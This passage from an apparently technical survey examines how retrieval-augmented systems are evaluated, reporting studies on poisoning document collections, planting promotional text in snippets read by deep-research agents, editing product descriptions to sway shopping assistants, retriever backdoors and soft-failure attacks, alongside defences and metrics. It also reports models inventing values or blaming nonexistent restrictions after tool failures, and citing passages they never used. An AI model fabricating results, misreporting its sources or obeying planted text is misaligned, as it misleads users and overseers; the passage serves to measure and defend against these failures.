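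The set contains only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous subjects, and off-topic passages are easy to recognise. But a harder test on small models gave nearly the same result. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters passages that the search had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. When explicitly instructed to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models attempted at most 3% of the questions. The much higher rates in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* suggest that models don't always follow such an instruction, perhaps because incomplete evidence is harder to recognise than absent evidence. A team that relies on the instruction to make retrieval failures show up in its final score would need to check that its own answerer follows it.

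### A second copy of the fact

The labelled passage may be missing while another passage contains the same fact, as with the repetitive company filings in Cho and Lee's benchmark. The answerer can then give a correct reply that the documents support.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are in long documents with charts and tables. In a sample from one standard benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a copy of a required fact outside the labelled evidence. The copy was typically a sentence that repeated a value from a chart. Human reviewers found copies that the original annotation had missed, which would put the true rate at about 30%. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one, and rare in tutorial slides.

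The experimenters then tested whether models use the copies. Each model received six pages containing the labelled evidence, a copy and distracting material. For the questions that the model answered correctly, they covered the labelled region with a grey box. In a separate run, they covered every known instance of the fact. For the text-only model, they replaced the words instead.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the labelled region covered | Still correct with every instance covered |
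|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the labelled region was covered, but not when the copies were covered too. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers, between 3.7% and 10.1%. Some answers stayed correct even with both the labelled region and the copies covered. Parametric knowledge may explain some of these, but in some cases the value was still visible in a figure or logo that the experimenters had not covered.

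The samples are small, and every input contained a copy by design, whereas in practice the search has to find one. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, a word-matching search returned both the labelled page and a copy in its top five results. The protection is also fragile, because the people maintaining the collection may not know that the system depends on the copy. If an editor deletes a summary that looks redundant, accuracy could fall even though the labelled passages are unchanged.

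### Rejecting a false passage

When a passage is false, the answerer can reply correctly only if it detects a conflict with its parametric knowledge or with other text in the context, and then resolves that conflict the right way. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested how well five models do this.

They started from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects with four options per question. For each of its 14,042 questions, they made a short reference article that states the correct option. A language model, Claude 3 Haiku, then produced twelve damaged versions of each article, using four types of corruption at three levels of severity:

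- Factual corruption replaces the correct option with a wrong one.
- Contradiction keeps the correct option but adds a statement that a different one is correct.
- Numeric typo changes a figure in the correct answer but leaves its letter alone.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three sentences on another topic.

The result is a single collection of 182,546 documents. For each of 700 test questions, the search returned five documents, and a filter controlled which versions it could choose from. The fifteen conditions were no retrieval, clean documents only, each of the twelve kinds of damage separately, and all versions mixed together. Five models answered every question under every condition, for a total of 52,500 evaluations. The retriever and prompt were the same throughout, so the test comes close to changing only the answerer while the damage stays fixed, although the models ran on different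 providers' software. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three levels of severity.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
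| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varies the most. Clean documents raise it from 42.3% to 98.6%, and factual corruption lowers it to about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Clean retrieval hides these differences almost completely. The five models' scores span 44 points without retrieval and 1.4 points with clean documents. This is partly due to the test design, because each clean article states the answer to the question the model is asked. Still, a team that tested only on a clean collection would conclude that the smallest model was nearly as good as the others.

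Closed-book accuracy does not reveal the differences either. Qwen3-32B scores 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without retrieval but about 45 points lower under factual corruption. Qwen3-32B answered 83.1% of the questions correctly closed-book and 29.9% with the false documents, so it kept at most 36% of its correct answers. Opus must have kept at least 68%, even if it correctly answered every question it had missed closed-book. Knowing an answer and keeping it when a document contradicts it are evidently separate abilities. Five models are too few to rule out a loose correlation between them, though, and the model with the least knowledge did come last.

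Claude 3 Haiku wrote the false documents, so models from the same family might recognise them more easily. This probably isn't the main reason for Opus's lead, because Claude Sonnet 4 is also in that family and scored 22 points lower than Opus under factual corruption.

Every model scored higher on the mixed collection than under factual corruption, even though the mixed collection had twelve damaged versions of every clean article and about 79% of the documents the search returned were damaged. The count of damaged documents overstates the danger. Of the thirteen versions of an article, seven give the correct option without contradicting it (the clean one, three with typos and three with off-topic sentences), three give it alongside a contradiction, and three give only a wrong option. An answerer that went with the majority would usually be right.

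For this reason, Yang, Ma and Du warn against treating accuracy on a mixed collection as a worst case. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B were less than a point apart on the mixed collection but 22 points apart under factual corruption. Both also did slightly worse with the mixed collection than with no retrieval.

Yang, Ma and Du found that relevance poisoning lowered scores by at most 5 points, and suggest that models discard off-topic text more easily than fluent misinformation. The result supports this less than it seems to, because the documents still contained the answer. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B would have fallen towards its closed-book score of 42% instead of scoring 94%. The benchmark therefore tests how models handle false and cluttered documents, but has no condition in which the evidence is missing.

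The contradiction scores are also hard to interpret, because the test accepts only a letter from A to D. Claude Sonnet 4's 51% is about what it would get by guessing between the two competing options. On *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which allows abstention, the same model detected the inconsistency in every task with contradictory evidence and declined to answer, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest. A low score under contradiction may therefore include cases where the model noticed the problem but could not report it.

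More blatant damage did not reliably do more harm. Factual corruption had about the same effect at all three levels of severity, and contradictions did the most harm at the middle level for four of the five models. However, the language model that wrote the documents also set those levels, and no human checked them.

### When passages displace a correct answer

Questions that a model can answer closed-book, without any passages, show directly whether it rejects false passages. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and gave both models the same sets of three passages. The study measures how often a model that answered correctly closed-book answers wrongly with the passages.

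GPT-4o answered 74 of the questions correctly closed-book. It got 28 of those 74 wrong even when given three genuine passages from Wikipedia, 31 when one of the three passages was false, 34 when two were false, and 42 when all three were false. Llama's error rate on the questions it knew rose from 42% with genuine passages to 56% with false ones.

GPT-4o's wrong answers were less assertive with genuine passages than with false ones. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and GPT-4o's average was 1.607 points higher with three false passages than with three genuine ones. Since the scale stops at 2, the average with genuine passages can't have exceeded 0.393, so at least 17 of those 28 wrong answers were rated 0. GPT-4o seems to have mostly treated the Wikipedia passages as inconclusive and hedged, whereas it answered assertively with false passages.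 For instance, when asked how many neurons the human brain contains, a model that had correctly answered 86 billion without passages answered 97 billion with false ones.

Astaraki and colleagues calculated the same ratio in their chemistry experiment and call it the *parametric suppression rate*:

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{\text{questions right closed-book and wrong with retrieval}}{\text{questions right closed-book}}.$$

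It averaged 6.7% over the eleven models, from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. These rates are far below Yigit-Sert's, most likely because nobody had planted false passages and the models could search again if the first results were poor. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Subtracting those changes would require repeating the closed-book run under the same conditions.

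Small models instructed to rely on the context rarely reject a false passage. Setiawan edited a gold passage so that it supported a wrong answer and placed it among four passages that did not contain the answer. Models that had abstained almost perfectly when evidence was missing answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct. The definition of sufficient context predicts this failure, because a false passage can make the context sufficient, and an instruction to abstain when the context is insufficient then no longer applies.

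Setiawan also tried comparing each reply with the model's closed-book answer and abstaining if they disagreed. The share of misleading questions the models answered fell to 13.3%, but the check also rejected many correct answers to questions with good evidence.

A wrong result does not always mean that the answerer believed the false passage. In *In RAG We Trust?*, the experimenter altered names, numbers or claims in up to three retrieved passages. Among questions that the model had answered correctly from unaltered passages, the share it no longer got right rose steadily:

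| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Replies containing the false value | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The last two columns cover all replies and overlap, because over half of the replies that contained a false value also declined to give a firm answer. With all three passages altered, the model mostly declined to give a firm answer. The end-to-end score falls sharply, as it should if the instruction keeps the model from answering from memory, but the drop alone doesn't show whether users get false answers or refusals.

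These figures replace an earlier version of the study, from which the author withdrew four claims. A programming error had put one altered passage into the supposedly clean baseline. The headline drop in accuracy, from 77.9% to 43.5%, had combined the effect of the alterations with a difference between two arms of the experiment. The author dropped a ranking of the three kinds of alteration because they had not changed equal numbers of passages. The software managed to alter numbers in all three passages in only 6% of cases, since many passages contained no suitable number. An apparent decline in unsupported statements came from a formula that counted every abstention as supported. The author also no longer recommends abstention as an easy warning sign of tampering, because passages that were merely useless also produced it in every run.

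### Training an answerer to resist

Developers can strengthen rejection through training. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces a method called Knowledgeable-R1, which uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. Here the reward is for a correct answer. The model answers each question several times without passages and several times with them. The method then treats the closed-book answers as if the model had given them with the passages in view, and calculates

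$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(U)}{\mathrm{std}(U)},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of one closed-book answer and $U$ contains the rewards of both kinds of answer to that question. If $\hat{A}_i$ is positive, training makes the model more likely to give that answer despite the passages. If it is negative, the method can shrink the penalty to as little as a hundredth, so that helpful passages during training don't teach the model to disregard its own knowledge.

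On multi-step questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer closed-book, this raised its accuracy from 32% to 90% with false passages and from 86% to 96% with correct ones. Across all the multi-step questions with false passages, including those the model could not answer closed-book, accuracy rose from 13% to 44%.

This is good for users, but it makes the final score a less reliable measure of the collection's quality. A team that switched to the trained model would see its accuracy on those questions more than triple, even though every false passage would still be in the collection. The remaining harm would fall mainly on questions the model cannot answer on its own, which are the ones people most need the documents for.

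### Inventing a value when retrieval returns nothing usable

It is hard to tell when a model has invented an answer, because a correct-looking reply may come from its training or from an overlooked copy of the missing passage. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) ruled out both sources by asking for exact values from fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance. The model had to look them up with a software tool that never returned a usable value, so the only honest reply was to report the failure.

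In one example, the tool returns the status "ok" and the characters "#Zx!!" where the account balance should be. An honest reply explains that the account service returned an unreadable value, while a fabricated one might give the balance as $4,182.30. Sethi and colleagues also count a reply as fabricated if it repeats the garbled characters as the balance, and as dishonest if it blames a restriction that does not exist. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash responded under a typical business prompt, with 86 questions in each row.

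| Status | Content returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| ok | Value redacted | 45.3% |
| ok | Value corrupted | 23.3% |
| ok | Value outdated or unavailable | 18.6% |
| ok | Required field missing | 14.0% |
| ok | Empty result | 8.1% |
| ok | Response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| error | Server error | 0.0% |
| error | Timeout | 0.0% |

The model always reported the failure honestly when the tool returned an error, but when the tool reported success, the model had to detect the problem itself and often did not. Only one of 5,111 responses across the study gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. Smaller models fabricated more often. The figure for redacted values may overstate the danger, however, because a reply that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as dishonest but would not mislead anyone.

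A failed document search usually resembles the "ok" rows. An embedding search returns the $k$ nearest chunks however far away they are, so it produces five passages even for a question the collection can't answer. Sethi and colleagues did not test irrelevant passages, but *LIT-RAGBench* also found that many models produced plausible, unsupported content when their documents were insufficient.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this behaviour because an invented balance and an honest report of failure both score zero. In everyday use, where there are no reference answers, a team may count how many questions the system answers, which treats invented answers as successes.

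A small change to the prompt cut dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write a line declaring the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, and 92 of 688 replies improved while one got worse. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. This difference may help explain why the small models in *In RAG We Trust?* and in Setiawan's study abstained so reliably when evidence was missing, since both set-ups gave them an explicit alternative to answering. The declaration would probably not stop the planted article about Utzon, because "Malmö" is a usable value for a birthplace and the model could declare the retrieval "OK".

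## When poisoned sources reach the context without changing the answer

Suppose an attacker plants a false article for each of 100 questions that visitors ask the library's assistant, and the assistant gives the false answer to nine of them. Search may have returned the false article for only ten questions, in which case the answerer repeated it almost every time. Or search may have returned it for 90 questions, and the answerer ignored it for 81 of them. The attack success rate is 9% in both cases, but the first library needs an answerer that rejects false articles more often, while the second library's search returns most of the planted articles.

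### Exposure, adoption and the base rate

Let $x$ be poison exposure and $y$ the rate of adoption on the exposed questions. Let $b$ be the rate at which the attacker's answer turns up with no planted document in the context. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = xy + (1-x)\,b.$$

The base rate $b$ is sometimes too large to ignore. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions through an undamaged collection, and found that 17 HotpotQA replies and 2 Natural Questions replies contained the answer an attacker would want. Some HotpotQA questions name two candidates and ask which is right, so a good reply can mention both, which probably explains part of the difference. When they planted five false passages per HotpotQA question, the count rose to 96. The attack accounts for only 79 of those, because the other 17 replies already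 contained the target answer without it.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) avoided this problem by promoting things that do not exist, such as a fictitious restaurant, so $b$ was zero. They tested three open deep-research systems, which run many web searches and then write a report with citations, on 176 questions in 11 topics. Whenever a search returned a chosen page that the public can post on, such as a Reddit thread, the test software added a promotional sentence to the snippet the agent received, without changing anything on the real web.

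With one altered page per topic, the Co-STORM system received the planted sentence in 60.6% of runs (exposure) and named the fictitious entity in 50.6% of those (adoption), or 30.7% of all reports. Exposure was 76.2% for STORM and 57.4% for OmniThink, and altering more pages raised it to as much as 90%. Across versions of the attack, adoption was between 49% and 62% for the two STORM systems and between 23% and 42% for OmniThink. OmniThink's adoption was lower partly because it passes only the best-matching pieces of text to the model that writes the report, so some of the poison that reached the agent never reached that model.

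The attack had a low success rate on two topics, for different reasons. When asked about weight-loss supplements, the agents almost never received the planted sentence because searches seldom returned the same public page twice. When asked about cryptocurrency, they received it but named the invented currency in at most 30% of those runs, compared with 67–100% for the planted name in questions about alternatives to a roadside-assistance club. Supplement questions were more vulnerable in a separate test, which used 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. Altering one page was enough to make reports recommend a non-existent compound 10% of the time.

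Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial systems without planting text on the live web, so they counted those systems' citations instead. Pages written by the public made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's system may rarely retrieve such pages, or it may retrieve them without citing them. Someone who sees only the report can't tell which, so they can't separate exposure from adoption.

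### Poison that never reaches the answerer

Many published attacks have very high success rates because the experimenters gave the planted text directly to the answerer. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, repeated seven such attacks with retrieval and reranking restored. The attacks edit a product's description so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. A retriever picks ten products, a reranker keeps five, and the answerer recommends three. The edited product started in tenth place, so it would not have reached the answerer without the edit.

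The table gives the percentage of cases in which the edited product survived each step. All rows are averages over two retrievers, and each of the last two also averages over three attacks. The final column comes from a run that skipped retrieval and always included the product in the reranker's input.

| Kind of edit | In the retriever's ten | In the answerer's five | Recommended | Recommended with retrieval skipped |
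|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| Text written by a language model | 91.8 | 57.3 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| Text altered token by token | 74.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The fixed instruction succeeded about two thirds less often once retrieval was restored. The whole loss came from edited products reaching the answerer less often, because the added instruction made their descriptions a worse match for the shopper's query. The answerer recommended 72% of the edited products that did reach it, compared with 63% when retrieval was skipped. Over all seven attacks, it recommended the edited product in 23% of cases, but in 78% of the cases where it saw the product. The 23% therefore greatly overstates the answerer's resistance.

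In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found an even larger drop in effectiveness for attacks that plant false answers. They ran three existing attacks on three question sets with six language models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded on 84–96% of questions when the system used a retriever alone, but on 12–37% when it also used chunking and a reranker.

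Accuracy recovered as well. On Natural Questions, the best-known of the three attacks had lowered Qwen3-Max's accuracy from 57.5% to 34.3%. In the longer pipeline it scored 58.1%, about the same as without an attack. Judged by the end-to-end score alone, the model appears to read false passages and ignore them. But in the shorter pipeline, the same model had given the attacker's answer to 86% of the questions.

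Nie and colleagues trace much of the loss to chunking, which can split a document so that no single piece matches the question as well as the whole did. They measure this with a ratio:

$$\text{signal retention} = \frac{\text{best match between the question and any one chunk}}{\text{match between the question and the whole document}}.$$

For the three attacks, the median was about 0.7 with 512-character chunks and about 0.3 with 128-character chunks. A team that enlarged its chunks for unrelated reasons could therefore lose some of this protection without noticing, because accuracy on an unpoisoned test set would not show the loss.

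Reranking doesn't always help. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, with retrieval held fixed, it raised the attacks' success by 16.5 points on average, because the reranker moved edited products up the list. Cutting the list to five lowered success by only 4.6 points. The same general-purpose language model did the reranking and wrote the recommendations, so text that influences its ranking may well influence its recommendations too. Nie and colleagues used rerankers trained specifically to score relevance, but the attacks also differed, so we can't tell from the two studies which kind of reranker is safer.

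### Poison that the answerer reads and rejects

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) planted five false passages for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and retrieved five passages per question. Contriever, a dense retriever, returned 98.4% of the planted passages, which filled 492 of the 500 retrieved places. At most one question can have had no planted passage in its context, and at most eight can have had any genuine passage.

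By this measure, retrieval failed almost completely, but the attack success rate ranged from 17% to 91%, depending on which model answered and what the system did with the passages after retrieving them. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the reply contains the false answer and not the correct one.

| Method applied after retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
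|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 91 | 88 |
| Perplexity filter (drops improbable text) | 85 | 91 | 87 |
| InstructRAG (explains which passages help) | 79 | 80 | 83 |
| RobustRAG (answers from passages separately) | 58 | 76 | 72 |
| RAGuard (drops suspicious passages) | 61 | 65 | 55 |
| Astute RAG (consults the model's own knowledge) | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| TrustRAG (filters, then resolves conflicts) | 41 | 29 | 21 |
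| SeCon-RAG (filters, then resolves conflicts) | 34 | 31 | 17 |

Attack success rate is a poor measure of how much poisoned text reaches the context. A team using SeCon-RAG with Mistral would see a rate of 17% and might conclude that its search was in reasonable shape, even though nearly all of the retrieved context was false. With a different retriever, DPR, and no defence, the attack succeeded on 73–74% of questions, even though the search returned only 52.2% of the planted passages and about half of the context was false.

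TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG both begin with a filter, but another of Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that most of their protection comes later, when the model compares the passages with each other and with information from its training. With Qwen2.5 7B, the filter let through 90.5% of the planted passages that search had returned, yet the attack success rate averaged 43.6% across the two methods, compared with 93.0% without a defence. These figures don't show how often the model replied correctly, because an attack also fails if the model declines to answer, gives some other wrong answer or mentions both candidate answers.

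When the context contains almost no genuine passages, this kind of protection depends mostly on whether the answerer can answer the question without retrieval. Suppose poisoned passages reach the context for every question, and the answerer adopts the poisoned answer on 10% of the questions it could answer without retrieval and 80% of the rest. If 90% of the test questions are ones it could answer without retrieval, the attack success rate is 17%. If only half of the visitors' questions are, the rate in use is 45%, even though the collection, search and model are the same.

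Genuine evidence in the context also seems to protect the answer. Dahal and Xiong grouped their HotpotQA questions, each with one planted passage, by how much of the gold evidence search also returned. The attacker's answer appeared in 10 of 21 replies when all of the evidence was there, 31 of 57 when part of it was, and 19 of 22 when none was. The groups are small, but the results suggest that an ordinary retrieval fault could make existing poison more effective. For example, a false article might sit in a library for years without changing answers because the real biography always appears beside it, then start changing them when an indexing error removes the biography.

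Changing the model that writes the answer carries the same risk. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 configurations built from two question sets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, several arrangements of the collection and two answering models. Exposure to poisoned passages depended mainly on the retriever, the question set and the number of passages retrieved. At the same exposure, using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout raised the attack success rate by about 17 points, and lowered abstentions by 8 points and correct answers by 9.

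The riskier model was the one that answered more readily, so "weaker" here doesn't necessarily mean smaller or less capable. *RAGSTRESS* likewise found that closed-book accuracy poorly predicted how well a model withstood false documents. A team that upgrades to a new model because it declines fewer questions may be losing the refusals that were all that kept the poisoned documents in its collection harmless.

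Masking differs from a gap in the test set, where a fault doesn't lower the score because it affects only questions that nobody tests. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) found in *Backdoor in the Loop* that tampering with a retriever so that it misbehaves only on certain questions changed F1 on ordinary questions by at most 1.92 points. Such a retriever would pass an ordinary test set.

### Attacks that a defence prevents and attacks that it introduces

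A defence changes replies on many questions, including some that were fine before. Dahal and Xiong therefore put each question to the system four times, keeping the answerer and the attacker's target the same:

| Collection | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $r_{c0}$ | $r_{c1}$ |
| Poisoned | $r_{p0}$ | $r_{p1}$ |

Each $r$ is the share of replies that contain the attacker's answer. Let $P$ be the share of questions on which the defence removes that answer from the reply under attack, and $J$ the share on which the defence brings it in. The net reduction is

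$$N = P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1}.$$

The change on the clean collection is

$$H = r_{c1} - r_{c0},$$

which is positive if the defence makes the attacker's answer more common even when nobody has planted anything. A third quantity compares how much the poison adds without the defence and with it:

$$\Gamma = (r_{p0} - r_{c0}) - (r_{p1} - r_{c1}) = N + H.$$

Dahal and Xiong tested three defences, using Llama 3 8B to answer the questions. KeywordAgg answers from passages separately and combines the results. TrustRAG is the method from Chen and colleagues' comparison. The prompt control is an instruction to the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The first two were adapted to a common test set-up, so their results may not carry over exactly to the original systems. The table gives counts out of 100 questions, with one planted passage per question.

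| Questions | Defence | Clean, off → on | Poisoned, off → on | $N$ | $H$ | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | KeywordAgg | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| HotpotQA | Prompt control | 17 → 4 | 60 → 72 | −12 | −13 | −25 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Natural Questions | KeywordAgg | 2 → 3 | 64 → 42 | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Natural Questions | Prompt control | 2 → 1 | 64 → 70 | −6 | −1 | −7 |
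| Natural Questions | TrustRAG | 2 → 11 | 64 → 46 | 18 | 9 | 27 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG prevented 20 of the 60 attacks but introduced 20 others, so the number of replies containing the attacker's answer did not change. Counting only the preventions would suggest that it stopped a third of the attacks. The 95% confidence interval for $N$ runs from −12 to 13, so the true effect could be a modest gain or a modest loss.

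$\Gamma$ can also be misleading. TrustRAG's value of 12 on HotpotQA comes entirely from the 12 extra replies on the clean collection, so the gap between clean and poisoned narrowed because the clean results got worse. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG ranks above KeywordAgg on $\Gamma$, even though KeywordAgg left fewer replies with the attacker's answer on both collections. Dahal and Xiong recommend reporting all three quantities together with the absolute rates.

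All these counts come from searching each reply for the attacker's answer, so "One article gives Malmö, but this appears to be wrong" would count as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of replies behind TrustRAG's 20 preventions and 20 introductions. They found that 16 preventions but only six introductions were genuine. In the other 14 introductions, the defended reply mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

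The language model GPT-4o mini then judged whether each saved reply endorsed the attacker's answer. On HotpotQA, endorsements fell from 35 without a defence to 11 with TrustRAG, so TrustRAG, which had seemed useless, was the best of the three defences by this measure. Its verdict was uncertain for 9 replies without a defence and 10 with TrustRAG. Even if all 10 uncertain replies with TrustRAG were endorsements and none of the 9 without it were, the count would still fall from 35 to 21.

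The hand check found a net gain of 10 questions, while the judge found 24. These results are compatible because the hand check covered only questions where the attacker's answer had appeared in or disappeared from the reply. On another 40 questions, the attacker's answer was in the reply both times, and some of those replies probably changed from asserting it to disputing it.

The prompt control still failed after rescoring. Telling this model to be careful made it endorse more falsehoods, with endorsements rising from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Rescoring also reversed the order of the other two defences on Natural Questions. The judge found 7 endorsements for TrustRAG and 20 for KeywordAgg, whereas string matching had found 46 and 42.

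In a blind check of 100 replies, the judge gave a definite yes or no on endorsement in 69 cases and matched a human's verdict in 64 of them. Its verdict was uncertain in another 26. Its verdicts on whether a reply was correct were much less reliable.

Nie and colleagues' figures seem to have the same counting problem. With a retriever alone, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer on 88.2% of Natural Questions and the correct answer on 32.6%. If both rates cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the replies contained both answers. Such a reply could carefully describe a conflict between sources or could just be confused, and neither rate distinguishes between these cases.

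Dahal and Xiong also tested how many planted passages it takes to mislead the answerer. They reran the successful attacks with only one planted passage in the context. This reproduced the attacker's answer in 57 of the 60 cases with one planted passage per question and in all 96 cases with five, which supports counting a question as exposed once a single planted passage enters the context. They also tried passages meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine one. Of 311 attempts, 27 produced the attacker's answer, and only 7 of those needed both passages.

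Planting more passages can make poisoning harder to detect. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that check the retrieval scores of the top five passages and make the system abstain if the pattern is unusual. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the best two caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA replies containing the attacker's answer when one passage was planted per question, but none of 96 when five were planted. A single planted passage tends to score well above its neighbours, but in the five-passage test all the top five passages were planted for every question, which left no genuine passage for comparison.

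### Replies that are vague instead of wrong

Some of the fall in endorsements with TrustRAG may have come from replies that gave no definite answer. Its replies were long, with a median of about 170 words, and on 200 questions from the clean HotpotQA collection, the judge could not decide whether 147 of the replies were correct.

Some attacks aim to cause a *soft failure*, which *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a reply that is fluent and on topic but avoids a definite answer, typically by citing made-up conflicts or uncertainty from the planted document. Asked where Utzon was born, the library's assistant might discuss Danish architecture, say that sources disagree about his early life, and mention both Copenhagen and Aalborg without choosing.

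Tests of the attack used only questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and a financial set that the undamaged system had answered correctly. The planted document reached the top five retrieved documents for 94–100% of the questions. Between 80% and 98% of the replies were then soft failures, and at most 14.5% were outright refusals. An older attack designed to provoke refusals produced them on up to 51% of questions, which makes it much easier to notice.

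The main tests used small and fairly old models (Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) to generate answers, and the same scale was used to guide the attack and measure usefulness, so the rates may be somewhat high. Checks with human raters and other judges supported the scoring.

Several common measurements would miss this damage. The attack success rate is near zero because the replies don't assert a false answer. When Zhang and colleagues ran standard classifiers for refusals and unsafe replies, both rates were effectively zero. Faithfulness to context could be high, since the planted document says that the sources disagree. Exact match would fall, but a looser accuracy score that only checks whether the reply contains the reference answer would mark the assistant's answer about Utzon as correct, because it includes "Copenhagen".

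Users are likely to blame soft failures on a gap in the collection. A librarian who agreed might have the system retrieve more passages, hoping that genuine ones would outweigh whatever was causing the confusion. In the experiments on Natural Questions, when the number of passages increased from four to ten, soft failures stayed at about the same level for the two Llama models and rose from 86% to 92% for Mistral.

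## Correct answers with wrong or unused citations

A correct answer can come with a wrong citation, so a visitor who checks one of the library assistant's answers by opening the cited passage may not find support for it there. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a retrieved passage about him. They then copied four words of that reply onto the end of another retrieved passage, the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model still named Heath Ledger but cited the plot summary, even though the passage about him was still in the context.

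In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term *post-rationalisation* for when a model recalls an answer from training and then cites whichever retrieved passage looks closest, perhaps because it contains the same words. That passage probably supports the answer if retrieval found the evidence, but it may only share a name with the answer if retrieval missed it.

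### Support without faithfulness

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given two retrieved documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. Suppose the model would have answered "Berlin" without either document. A citation to the first document would support the answer but be unfaithful, because the model did not get the answer from it. A citation to the second would also be unfaithful, and it would not support the answer.

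A model that learned the answer from the first document would produce the same text, so no one can measure faithfulness by reading replies. A visitor who only wants to confirm a fact just needs the citation to support the answer. Faithfulness matters more to the people who maintain the collection, because a supporting citation that the model never used makes it look as if retrieval contributed to the answer.

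Some systems write the answer first and add citations in a separate step. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design, because the added source played no part in composing the answer. That judgment seems too strong for the methods that *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes, which trace sources from the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets and found a trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how often the citations are correct. With both approaches, citation quality depended mainly on retrieval.

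### Precision and recall for a three-claim reply

Two scores summarise citation support. In their simplest form,

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}, \qquad \text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims supported by their citations}}{\text{all claims that need a citation}}.$$

Suppose the library's assistant has retrieved the opera house passage [1], Utzon's biography [2] and a chunk about a museum in Aalborg [3]. It replies:

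- Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House [1].
- He was born in Copenhagen [3].
- He grew up in Aalborg [2][3].

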